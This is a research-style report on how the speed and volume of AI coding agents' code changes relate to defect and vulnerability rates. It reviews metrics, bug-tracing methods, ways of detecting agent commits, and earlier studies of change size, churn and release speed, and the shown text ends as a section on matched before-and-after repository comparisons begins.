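# Do the volume and speed of code changes made by AI agents raise defect and vulnerability rates?

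## How velocity, defects and vulnerabilities are measured in repositories

An AI coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Given a task, it searches the code, edits files and runs the tests, feeding the results back into the model until the task looks finished. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier assistants, which only complete the line or block that a programmer is typing. An agent can turn a bug report into a finished change. Because one developer can run several agents at once, a project can now make many more changes in a month than its members could write themselves.

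The volume of code changes is growing on GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that developers sent code to the site 17.9 billion times in its latest reporting year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 17% of the changes people proposed through the site in March 2026 and more than 40%, some 110 million, in September. More code brings more mistakes even if quality holds steady, and speed or volume might also make each change worse. Researchers look for both effects in software projects' records, and their answers depend heavily on what they count.

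### Commits, pull requests and churn

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a folder whose complete history is recorded by a version-control program, nearly always Git. They save each finished set of edits as a commit, which records the lines removed and added, the author, the date and a short message such as "Fix rounding in invoice total". Anyone can later return the files to their state before or after any commit, and can use Git to find which commit last changed a given line.

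In larger projects, people seldom commit directly to the main copy of the code. They commit to a branch, which is a parallel copy, and open a pull request, which asks the project to merge the branch into the main copy. Automated tests run, colleagues comment, and a maintainer merges or closes the request. Many projects "squash" when merging, so ten small commits become one large one in the history. The number of commits therefore depends on how a project merges changes as well as how much work was done.

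Change velocity is how much code a project changes per unit of time, usually measured in commits, merged pull requests or added lines per month. Across GitHub, monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. Churn is the number of lines that people or agents add, change or delete in a piece of code over a period, especially soon after it was first written. A function that a developer writes on Monday, rewrites on Thursday and half deletes the following week has high churn, even if it ends up short.

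Line counts are an unreliable measure because a few enormous commits, such as a copied library or a regenerated data file, swamp the rest. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. The median commit signed by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for the median human commit of the same period. But the mean was about 635 lines for Claude Code and about 720 for humans, so the same data can support the claim that agents make larger changes or that they make smaller ones.

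### Defects, vulnerabilities and warnings

A defect is a fault that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended, such as a shop that charges postage on orders that should ship free. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. Most defects are of no use to an attacker, and a vulnerability may never affect ordinary users. CWE and CVE are public catalogues. CWE lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection, which is the type in the login form example, and each CVE entry records one vulnerability. CVE counts depend on how much attention security researchers give to the code as well as on its quality, since a vulnerability that nobody looks for gets no record.

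Static-analysis warnings are easier to collect. A static-analysis tool reads code without running it and flags patterns that often cause problems, so a researcher can scan a commit on the day it lands. Some warnings are false alarms, and many concern style or duplication that may never cause a failure. A rise in warnings is therefore evidence of risk, but not a direct measure of failures in use.

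Defects take time to appear in a repository's record because somebody has to run into the fault, report it and fix it. Older commits have therefore had more time for their bugs to surface. Most agent commits are recent, so a fair comparison matches them with human commits of the same age.

### Totals and rates

The number of defects that a project takes on in a month is the product of two quantities:

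*defects introduced = number of changes × probability that a change introduces a defect*

A project can add more defects each month even as a smaller share of its changes are defective. Suppose a project makes 100 changes a month, of which 10% are defective. If each defective change contains exactly one defect, which is a crude but usable assumption, the project adds 10 defects a month. It then adopts agents and makes 400 changes a month, of which 8% are defective. It now adds 32 defects a month, more than three times as many.

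The increase of 22 defects combines a volume effect and a rate effect. At the old rate of 10%, 400 changes would have brought 40 defects, so the volume effect is 30 more defects than before. The lower rate reduces that total by 8, which is the rate effect. To hold the monthly total at 10, the project would have had to cut its defect rate to 2.5%, a quarter of the old rate.

Size complicates matters because a longer change has more places where defects can occur. The last column below keeps the 400 changes but makes each three times as long, roughly the ratio between the medians that Horikawa and colleagues found. The defect rates are invented.

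| | Before agents | Four times the changes | Four times the changes, each three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Lines per change | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that a change is defective | 10% | 8% | 15% |
| Defects per month | 10 | 32 | 60 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

In that last column, defects per change go up by half, defects per line fall by half, and defects per month go up sixfold. A researcher could report any of the three as the main result. A reviewer deciding how closely to read the next change needs the figure per change, while the monthly total matters more to people who use or maintain the software. Defects per line (defect density) is not a neutral measure of code quality because padding lowers it. If an agent writes 60 lines where a person would write 20, its code will have a third of the defect density with the same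 number of bugs. A team can also lower defects per change by splitting the same work into smaller commits.

Velocity itself raises the defect rate only if the probability in the formula rises as changes multiply. This could happen through the size of changes, as in the table. It could also happen because programmers become less familiar with the code. A programmer who wrote a module remembers why an odd line is there, but one who has approved fifty agent edits to it since Monday may not. Reviewers may also have less time for each change. If a team has 50 hours a month for review, it can spend half an hour on each of 100 changes, but only seven and a half minutes on each of 400. Automated tests don't become less thorough in this way, so the effect should be weaker in projects that rely on them.

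An agent's changes may also be more or less likely to contain defects than a person's at any speed. Suppose a project's defect rate was 10% before it adopted an agent, and 12% of the agent's changes are defective in slow and busy months alike. The project's rate rises, but velocity is not the cause. Separating the effect of the author from the effect of speed requires data on the same authors working at different speeds. Adopting an agent usually changes both at once, and even difference-in-differences designs, which compare the change in adopting projects with the change in similar projects that did not adopt, do not separate them.

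### Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

To estimate the probability at all, researchers must know which commits were bad. The standard method is SZZ, which takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works backwards from a repair. Here is the history of a small invented web shop:

- **Commit A, March.** Ana adds free postage for large orders with the line `if total > 50`. The offer should include orders of exactly 50, so the line is wrong from the start.
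- **Commit B, April.** Ben renames a variable, and the line becomes `if basket_total > 50`. The program behaves as before.
- **Commit C, May.** A coding agent adds a line nearby that writes a message to the log.
- **Commit D, June.** Ana changes `>` to `>=` under the message "Fix bug: postage charged on orders of 50". While she is there she also rewords the agent's log message.

SZZ then proceeds as follows.

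1. Search the commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug", or for the number of a bug report. Commit D matches.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted. Git stores a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so the list holds the old postage condition and the old log line.
3. Ask Git, with the command `git blame`, which commit last touched each of those lines before the fix. The answers are B for the condition and C for the log line.
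4. Mark those commits as bug-inducing.

Both answers are wrong. Ana's commit A is cleared, Ben is blamed for a rename, and the agent is blamed for a bug it had no part in.

Each slip in the example illustrates a general type of error. Ben's rename is a refactoring, a change to the form of code but not its behaviour. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports that refactorings account for 6.5% of the commits that SZZ wrongly flags. The log line is an unrelated edit included in a fix. SZZ can also fail when a bug is caused by missing code. If Ana's function had crashed on an empty basket, the fix would have added a check and deleted nothing, leaving SZZ no line to trace. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a developer renames a function and forgets to update the code that calls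 it. The later fix changes the calling code, whose history does not lead to the rename. In the Linux kernel, more than 13% of bug-inducing commits share no file with the commit that fixed them.

The keyword search in step 1 also makes mistakes. It misses "Handle empty basket", which repairs a bug without using a keyword, and it counts "Fix typo in manual", which repairs none. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, checked a keyword classifier against 288 commits. Of the commits it labelled as fixes, 91% were fixes, and it found 82% of the real ones. That is decent, but agents write long messages, and each extra word is another chance for a false match. In the data of Horikawa and colleagues, the median Claude Code message in a typical repository has 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. Studies that count fixes by keyword therefore probably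 overstate how many fixes agents make.

Risse and Böhme measured overall accuracy on 200 Linux fixes whose developers had named the commit that introduced the bug. About half of the commits that the original SZZ picked were correct (a precision of 0.49), and it found three in five of the bug-introducing commits (a recall of 0.60). Twenty years of refinements helped little. A variant that filters out refactorings scored slightly below the original, and the best method of 2025 raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.54 to 0.64. A coding agent that searches the history of the affected files reached 0.81. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code the whole repository with no set procedure. It scored 0.771 on 79 Java bugs, and 0.938 after they corrected mistakes in the reference answers and ambiguities over which commit counts as introducing the bug, so part of the apparent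 error came from the benchmark.

These errors may affect human and agent commits unequally, which would bias a comparison between the two rather than only blur it. An agent that reformats a whole codebase becomes the last author of thousands of lines and is blamed for every old bug in them. An agent that writes new code and omits a safety check is not blamed, because the eventual fix only adds lines. A study can therefore overstate or understate the agents' defect rate, depending on the kind of work they did.

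### Recognising an agent's work

Researchers also need to know which commits an agent made. Git records whatever author name the committer's settings supply, so they look for traces the tools leave. Khosravani and Mockus searched for these traces in World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories, and checked 495 of their detections by hand.

Some agents, such as Cognition's Devin, commit under their own accounts, so their commits can be found by searching for the account name. All 184 Devin matches that Khosravani and Mockus checked were correct. This search misses commits that an agent makes under a developer's name. For Claude Code, searching by bot account found only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits that all methods together found in the October 2025 snapshot.

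Nearly all the rest came from trailers, which are lines at the end of a commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Of the message signatures that the two authors checked, three quarters were genuine in that snapshot and nine in ten in the April 2026 snapshot. A trailer does not show how much of the commit the agent wrote, and developers can switch trailers off. Claude Code lets users replace the trailer text, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) lets them remove it, and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases, as Horikawa and colleagues note.

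Branch names can identify agents that work through pull requests. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of markers of agent activity, including the `codex/` prefix that OpenAI's Codex gives its branches. This method misses agents that commit directly to the main branch, and commits themselves don't record the branch name.

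Looking for configuration files is the broadest way to detect agent use. Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the repository, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, so the file can reveal a tool that leaves no signature in commits. Copilot had such files in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 snapshot but left a signature in fewer than 0.5% of commits. However, a file proves only that somebody set the tool up. Of 21,078 projects with Claude files, 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's signature. The method also misses projects that keep all their agent files out of the shared history, which Robbes and colleagues estimate is a fifth of projects with such files.

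Studies that identify agents by their pull requests can cover a very different mix of agents from studies that use commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared the agent commits they found in World of Code with AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 recognisable commits in World of Code, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Projects that squash Codex's pull requests remove its name from the commit record, whereas Claude Code mostly commits directly. The commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories in which AIDev found Codex. Because Codex supplied 87% of the pull requests in that version of AIDev, studies that use it are largely about Codex.

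Pull requests and direct commits also contain different kinds of work. For Devin, which uses both, new features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. New features and fixes may well carry different risks, so two careful studies of AI agents could find different defect rates simply because one used pull requests and the other used commits.

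Unsigned agent work causes a different problem, because it is counted as human. Suppose people's commits are defective 10% of the time and agents' 16%. If agents wrote a third of the supposedly human commits, the human rate would appear to be 12%, and the gap would shrink from six points to four. The share of hidden agent commits may be large. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found that the median supposedly human commit added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones, a jump they consider implausible without hidden agents. According to GitHub, agent-drafted pull requests grew about sixfold between March and September 2026, while their share rose from 17% to just over 40%. This means that all other pull requests grew by well over half. People may have become that much busier, but unlabelled agent work seems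 a likelier explanation.

Sometimes no one can tell whether an AI agent wrote a particular change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor replied that AI had only autocompleted code, and the commits carried no agent signature. The same team trained classifiers to spot agent commits after removing every signature. The best classifier ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time, based mostly on message length and change size. At the real proportion of agent commits, however, two in three of the commits it flagged were human.

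### How much of the code now involves agents

The newest counts vary widely, mainly because they count different things. All of them are lower bounds so far as they rest on signatures.

| Share with agent traces | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | commits in 1,226 established, busy repositories | June 2025 to August 2026 | Horikawa and colleagues |
| 6.7% | commits, other than those of ordinary bots, in projects with at least one agent commit | March 2026 | Khosravani and Mockus |
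| 26% to 33% | GitHub projects created before September 2025 | early April 2026 | Robbes and colleagues |
| 72% to 76% | GitHub projects created since then | early April 2026 | Robbes and colleagues |
| over 40% | pull requests opened on GitHub | September 2026 | EconoTimes |

The two Robbes rows count a project as an adopter if it shows any trace of an agent, even a single commit, which is why those figures are much higher than the shares of commits. The same analysis, run on 21 February 2026, put adoption among older projects at 22% to 29%, and it rose by about four points in the next six weeks. The sample of new projects includes only those with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour agent-heavy projects, since a project has to be prolific to pass the filter within a few months of its creation. Horikawa and colleagues' 6% leaves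 out Codex because its commits carry none of the marks they searched for.

Among new projects with agent files, 42% had agents in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 20% of the older ones. New projects without agents are becoming scarce, so researchers who want an agent-free comparison group increasingly have to use old repositories or data from before agents existed.

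## Studies of code written by people: change size, churn and release speed

Companies and open-source projects kept detailed histories of their changes long before agents existed, and researchers used those histories to study which changes go wrong. They repeatedly found that large changes introduce defects more often than small ones, and that heavily edited code has more defects than code left alone. But studies of faster release schedules mostly found that quality did not decline. Agents can make changes larger and schedules faster at the same time, so it matters what each of these studies measured.

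### The size of a change

*Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (Mockus and Weiss, 2000) presented an early model of the probability that a request to modify software would introduce a defect. It used data from 5ESS, a Lucent telephone switch with millions of lines of code. The probability rose with the number of lines added, the number of separate changes that made up the request and the number of subsystems they touched, and fell with the programmer's experience. New features were riskier than fixes, because fixes tend to be much smaller.

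Purushothaman and Perry (2005) measured the effect of change size in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*. Their earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, describes the method and analyses the same kind of data. They studied one 5ESS subsystem of nearly 2 million lines, on which developers had carried out 31,884 modification requests. They counted all the edits that a request made to one file as a single change, which gave 72,258 changes. They called a change faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines, much as SZZ does.

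In a project that inspected its code, Purushothaman and Perry found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced a fault, compared with nearly 50% of changes longer than 500 lines. Inserting a single line introduced a fault about 2% of the time, and modifying one did so nearly 5% of the time. They found no credible evidence that deletions of fewer than ten lines caused faults. In larger changes, new lines caused more faults than modified ones, perhaps because developers take more care over existing code. Purushothaman and Perry think the fault rate for one-line changes could be much higher in a team without inspections.

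In this subsystem, about half of the changes altered fewer than 10 lines, and 95% altered fewer than 50. Small changes are also common in open-source projects. Riehle reports in *The dominance of small code contributions* that one line was the most common commit size, accounting for over 12% of a sample of more than 8 million commits. The median Claude Code commit, at 60 lines, would be large by these older standards, but the comparison is rough because a commit can span several files and each 5ESS change covered only one. The older studies have the least evidence on changes of several hundred lines, which an agent can produce in minutes.

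*When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005), the paper that introduced SZZ, found the same pattern in two open-source projects. It covered 78,954 changes to Eclipse, a programming environment, and 109,658 to Mozilla, the code base behind the Firefox browser. In Eclipse, changes that later needed a fix touched 7.5 files on average, compared with 2.6 for the rest. In Mozilla the averages were 5.2 and 2.0. A few very large changes pull these averages up; the standard deviation among Eclipse's fix-inducing changes was 44 files.

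Part of the gap comes from the method. Śliwerski and colleagues marked a whole change as fix-inducing if any one of its files was. A change to 50 files has 50 chances of being marked, even if each file's edit is no worse than average. This is a fair way to measure the risk of a change, but we can't tell from it whether programmers make more mistakes per file when they change many files at once.

The purpose of a change also matters, though the studies disagree about how. In Eclipse, 24% of file edits made to fix a bug needed another fix later, compared with 8% of other edits. In Mozilla, the figures were 45% and 38%. Nearly 40% of bug fixes in the 5ESS subsystem led to further bugs. Mockus and Weiss found that fixes were safer than other changes, but they attributed this to the fixes' smaller size, so a fix could still be riskier than a new feature of the same length. Fixes are also made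 in code that has already proved faulty. Comparisons of agents with people therefore have to account for the mix of fixes and new features.

The largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013), covers more than 250,000 changes in six open source projects, such as the database PostgreSQL, and five commercial ones. The researchers recorded 14 properties of each change, including its size, the number of files it touched, whether it fixed a defect and how experienced its author was. They fitted a statistical model to predict which changes would introduce defects.

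Changes that touched more files, or added more lines relative to the length of the files, were riskier in both the open-source and the commercial projects. A developer's experience had no consistent effect. It raised the risk in two open-source projects and one commercial one, and lowered it in three other open-source projects. The paper suggests that experienced developers may get the harder parts of a system to work on.

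On changes it had not seen before, the model caught 64% of the defective ones, but only 34% of the changes it flagged were defective. An average open-source project in the sample made 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model would have flagged 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 were defective. The size and spread of a change considerably affect the odds that it introduces a defect, but most changes that look risky do not introduce one.

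### Code that changes often

Other researchers studied whether frequent editing of files or whole components over months or years predicts defects. Graves, Karr and colleagues used the history of 5ESS up to March 1994 to predict faults over the following two years. Once they accounted for how many times developers had changed a module, its length did not improve the predictions. Their best model added up a contribution from every past change, giving the most weight to large and recent changes.

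Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), measured all the changes to Windows Server 2003 between its original release and its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The code had 45 million lines, compiled into 2,465 binaries (the program files that Windows runs). They tested how well two kinds of churn measure explained differences in defects per thousand lines between binaries. Absolute measures, such as the number of lines changed, explained 5% of the variation. Relative measures, which divide one count by another, explained 81%.

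The table gives the rank correlation of each relative measure with defect density. A value of 1 would mean that the binaries fall in the same order whether ranked by that measure or by defect density.

| Relative measure for each binary | Correlation with defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Lines added or changed ÷ total lines | 0.88 |
| Files changed ÷ total files | 0.87 |
| Lines deleted ÷ total lines | 0.80 |
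| Weeks of editing ÷ total files | 0.73 |
| Lines edited ÷ weeks of editing | 0.37 |
| Number of changes ÷ files changed | 0.29 |
| Lines added or changed ÷ lines deleted | 0.29 |
| Lines edited ÷ number of changes | 0.26 |

The four strongest measures all divide by the size of the binary, as defect density does, and the four weakest do not. Some of the 81% therefore comes from the shared divisor. Suppose developers change 1,000 lines in each of two binaries and introduce five defects in each. One binary has 10,000 lines and the other 100,000. The smaller one has ten times the relative churn and ten times the defect density, though the changed lines were equally buggy in both. The Windows result is consistent with changed lines introducing defects at a fairly steady rate. It is weaker evidence that rewriting a large share of a program makes each changed line more likely to contain a defect.

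The measure closest to velocity is lines edited per week of editing, which has a modest positive correlation of 0.37. This measure also has a correlation of 0.84 with the size of individual changes, so it is hard to distinguish working fast from making large changes in the Windows data.

Five years later, *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues, 2010) tested a measure closer to pure frequency, the change burst, which is a run of consecutive changes to the same component in a short period. In Windows Vista, bursts predicted defective components with precision and recall above 90%, better than churn, code complexity or organisational structure, but in Eclipse they did no better than ordinary measures of change activity. Kamei and colleagues suggest this is because commercial projects have a controlled process with a testing phase before release, so bursts stand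 out, while open-source projects change at a more even pace.

Their own results on timing also depended on the kind of project. In all six open-source projects, a change to recently edited files was more likely to introduce a defect, but in two of the five commercial projects it was less likely. This may be because the commercial data counted mainly defects that customers reported after a release, and much of the commercial development happened long before the release date.

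None of this establishes that frequent editing causes defects. A module may go through twenty revisions because its requirements keep shifting or because its design was poor from the start, and it would then have many defects at any pace of work. A person who rewrites a function three times is usually struggling with it, but an agent may do so because each attempt costs a few cents. If so, the link between churn and defects would weaken without any change in code quality.

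### Vulnerabilities

Security flaws follow a similar pattern, though the samples are much smaller. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) covers 34 releases of the Firefox browser, each with more than 2 million lines, and Red Hat's distribution of the Linux kernel, which had 258 known vulnerabilities in 13,568 files. In both projects, the files with a known vulnerability had more commits and more changed lines than the rest. In Firefox, the number of commits to a file was enough on its own to find at least 70% of the vulnerable files with a false-alarm rate below 25%. In the kernel, only the number of developers who had worked on a file came close to that.

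These models would still waste most of a security reviewer's time, because less than 1.4% of the files in each project were vulnerable. If 140 of 10,000 files are vulnerable, a model that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 25% of the others will pick out 112 vulnerable files and 2,465 harmless ones, so about 4% of its warnings will be right. Shin and colleagues reported precision below 5% for both projects. Busy files also attract more attention from security researchers, who may find more flaws there for that reason alone.

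*When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) examined single commits, which is closer to the question about agents. The study traced 68 vulnerabilities in the widely used Apache web server by hand to the 124 commits that had contributed the vulnerable code over 17 years. Those commits had, on average, more than twice the churn of other commits, even after adjusting for code length. A commit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. Tracing by hand is more reliable than the automated SZZ method, but 124 commits from one project is a small sample, and the two findings may overlap if newcomers tend to submit large patches.

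The result about Apache's newcomers might matter as much as the results about change size. An agent can edit any file in a project, including files its user has never opened. Whether that user resembles a newcomer depends on how carefully they read the agent's work, which the older studies did not measure.

### More defects per change, fewer per line

The 5ESS figures look very different per line. If 4% of one-line changes are faulty, 1,000 lines changed one at a time would include up to 40 faulty changes. If half of all 500-line changes are faulty, the same 1,000 lines would include one faulty change on average. A 500-line change is therefore at least twelve times as likely to be faulty as a one-line change, but seems up to 40 times safer per line.

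Some of that contrast comes from how the researchers counted. They recorded whether a change contained at least one fault, so a 500-line change with six faults counted once. A simple model corrects for this. Suppose that every line has the same small chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. For a change of 500 lines to be faulty half the time, that chance must be

*1 − 0.5^(1/500) ≈ 0.14% per line.*

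A one-line change would then be faulty 0.14% of the time, but the observed figure was as high as 4%. So even after the correction, the line in a one-line change may have been nearly 30 times as risky as a line in a large one. This isn't very surprising, because someone who changes a single line is often altering a condition or calculation in working code, where a mistake matters. A new 500-line file contains many lines that can hardly be wrong, such as declarations and closing brackets.

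Koru, Zhang and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in modules, the files or classes that make up a program. Their paper, *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship for Software Modules*, covered four large programs, including Mozilla and Eclipse. Larger classes had more defects, but the number of defects grew more slowly than class size, so small classes had more defects per line. The researchers calculated that in Mozilla and Eclipse, spending 80% of inspection effort on 100-line classes and the rest on 1,000-line classes would bring more than twice the benefit of the opposite split.

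Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, described a curve in which defect density falls steeply as very small modules grow, then rises gently beyond a certain size. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether density rises or falls with size because their samples covered only one side of the curve. Malaiya concluded that avoiding very small modules may help more than avoiding very large ones. However, a falling curve appears even if defects have nothing to do with size, because one defect gives a density of 10 per 1,000 lines in a 100-line module but only 1 in a 1,000-line module.

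The best way to use limited reviewing time depends on whether risk is measured per change or per changed line. Kamei and colleagues asked what share of defective changes a team would find if it could review only a fifth of all changed lines. Picking changes at random would find 20%. Starting with the changes that their model rated riskiest found only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, because those changes were very large and quickly used up the reviewing time. Ordering changes by a second model, which predicted risk per changed line, found 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones. In the commercial projects, changes that touched more files had a higher risk per change but a lower risk per line.

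Splitting a large change into small ones lowers the number of defects per change without necessarily preventing any. In the simple model above, a 500-line change has a 50% chance of being faulty and contains 0.69 faults on average. If a developer submits the same lines as ten 50-line changes, each has a 6.7% chance of being faulty, but together they still contain 0.69 faults on average. Splitting reduces the total only if reviewers and tests catch more faults when they get the code in small pieces. It can also make faults easier to find later, because a team that knows which change broke something has 50 lines to search instead of 500.

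If size predicts defects so well, a comparison of agents and people must decide how to handle it. Software researchers argued over a similar problem twenty years ago, when they were testing whether measures of design, such as how strongly a class depends on others, predict defects. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001), in *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, showed that size distorted the results. Large classes tend to score high on these measures and also to have more defects, so a measure could appear to predict defects merely because it tracks size. Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that a later study by Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusion for most such measures, and that both teams recommended always controlling for size.

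In a published comment on the paper by El Emam and colleagues, Evanco (2003) objected that a confounding variable has to come before the variable whose effect it distorts, and that size does not come before the design measures. The objection also applies to comparisons of agents with people. Suppose both introduce a defect in 4% of 20-line changes and 12% of 60-line changes, but people mostly write short changes and agents mostly write long ones. A comparison of all changes would then show agents' changes to be nearly three times as risky, while a comparison of only changes of equal size would show no difference.

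Whether to control for change size depends on why agents' changes are larger. If agents write longer code for the same task, the extra length is a result of using them, and controlling for size hides part of their effect on defects. The uncontrolled figure is then the right one for predicting how a project's defect rate per change will shift when it adopts agents. If developers instead give agents bigger tasks, size is a confounder and researchers should control for it. Both probably happen in most repositories, and commit data alone is not enough to separate them, so a careful study would report both figures.

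### Release speed

How often a project releases its software is separate from how large its changes are. Firefox's major versions could take a year or more until 2011, when it began releasing a new version every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. Under the six-week schedule, users did not run into significantly more bugs after a release and developers fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after users started it.

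*Rapid Releases and Patch Backouts* (Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt, 2015) compared how often Mozilla's developers backed out patches before and after the same switch to rapid releases. A backout is the withdrawal of a patch already in the code, usually because it broke something. Developers backed out a larger share of patches after the switch. Much of the increase came from early backouts, and the paper connects it to changes in Mozilla's process. New patches now went first to separate integration branches, where automated tests ran and developers known as sheriffs removed whatever broke the build. A higher backout rate can therefore mean that a project is catching more of its mistakes, and reverted commits are an ambiguous measure of agents' code for the same reason.

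*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues, 2015) compared the activity of 246 GitHub projects before and after they adopted continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests every proposed change. After adopting it, the projects merged more pull requests from their core developers. Those developers also reported more bugs, but outside users did not. Most likely, the projects made more changes and found more of the resulting bugs before users encountered them.

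Facebook went further and released many small updates to its site every day. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) found that neither productivity nor quality suffered as Facebook's engineering team grew twentyfold and its code fiftyfold. OANDA, a currency-trading firm, worked the same way on a far smaller scale. Several of the researchers worked at the two companies, which had chosen the practice and invested in making it work. The paper therefore shows that fast release can be safe, but not that it usually is.

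Surveys cover many more organisations. DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google, has surveyed software teams every year since the mid-2010s. In its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, the best-performing teams deployed 208 times as often as the worst, and their changes were one-seventh as likely to disrupt the service and need repair. The teams reported these numbers themselves. Good tests can help a team both release often and avoid failures, so the correlation does not show that a struggling team would improve by releasing more often.

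These results are consistent with the findings on size. A project that rewrites 6,000 lines a year can ship them in one release or in fifty releases of 120 lines. If each line carries the same risk, the year's total of defects is the same, but each small release is much less likely to contain a defect than the single large one. The studies of commits compared changes of different sizes, while the studies of release speed compared how often projects shipped. Shipping more often usually made each release smaller, and the projects in the release-speed studies had strong automated tests to stop bad changes before they reached users.

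Bursts and churn measure how much work developers do on a component, such as twenty edits in a week, so the findings on them conflict less with fast release than they seem to. Twenty releases in a month may contain no more work than a single release. Firefox's developers wrote patches both before and after the switch to a six-week schedule, which mainly changed when the patches reached users.

When agents take a project from 100 commits a month to 400, they add more code as well as speeding up releases. Facebook is the closest of these precedents because its code base grew so much, but it had twenty times as many engineers to check the result. In a project that adopts agents, the number of people usually stays the same. The older evidence therefore shows that frequent releases are harmless when total work stays roughly level, or when the people and tests that check it grow too. It provides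 little evidence about a fourfold increase in code with the same reviewers.

### What the older findings predict for agents

If only the size of a change affected its risk, a change of a given length would be equally risky in a quiet month and a busy one. An agent's change three times as long as a person's would be nearly three times as likely to introduce a defect, as long as defect rates were low, and a project's total defects would grow roughly in proportion to the number of lines changed. Finding that agents and people had the same defect rate for changes of equal length would support this account, and teams could then forecast defects from the volume of code alone.

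If only the frequency of changes matters, the risk of a change, even a short one, would rise with the number of changes around it. People's changes would get worse along with the agents', because everyone would be working on code that others had just altered. The effect should be strongest in files that several agents or people edit in the same week, as with the bursts of changes in Windows Vista. Splitting work into smaller commits would do harm if it meant more interleaved edits to the same files.

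The third possibility is that a project can absorb more changes with no loss of quality until its reviewers and tests can no longer keep up, and then quality drops quickly. Projects with few tests or few maintainers would lose quality, while well-tested projects would maintain theirs, as Facebook did. Kamei and colleagues give one reason why human review might fail before automated checks do. They argue for reviewing a change as soon as it arrives, while its design is still fresh in the developer's mind, but a developer who approves an agent's change may never have had its design in mind.

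| Observation | If only size matters | If only frequency matters | If checking capacity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sized changes in quiet and busy months | Equal risk | More risk in busy months | More risk in busy months, but only where reviewers or tests are overloaded |
| One large change split into ten, with no other changes to the process | Fewer defects per change, same total | More defects in total if the ten overlap with other edits | Fewer defects reach users if reviewers read small changes more closely |
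| Twice as many changes of the same size | Twice the defects | More than twice | Twice until capacity runs out, then more than twice |
| More tests or reviewers at the same volume | Little difference | Little difference | Fewer defects reach users |

These accounts can all be partly true, and an agent may also write better or worse code than a person at any size or speed. To isolate that last effect, a researcher would have to compare agents' and people's changes of similar length and purpose, from the same project and month, that went through the same checks. The effect of checking capacity would be clearest in projects that adopted agents at about the same time but had different levels of automated test coverage beforehand. If capacity is the limit, the defect rate per change should rise most in the projects with the lowest coverage, for people's changes as well as agents'.

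## Matched comparisons of repositories before and after they adopt AI coding tools

A project that adopts a coding agent usually changes in other ways at the same time. It may gain contributors, start on a major new version or lose its developers' interest. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate these changes from the agent's effect. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *From Conversation to Contribution*, using 608 open-source repositories whose developers had saved their conversations with AI tools alongside the code. The average repository had 19.2 commits a month before its first saved conversation and 7.7 afterwards. AI tools are unlikely to have caused this 60% drop. Most of the repositories were young, and many young open-source projects start with a burst of work and then go quiet.

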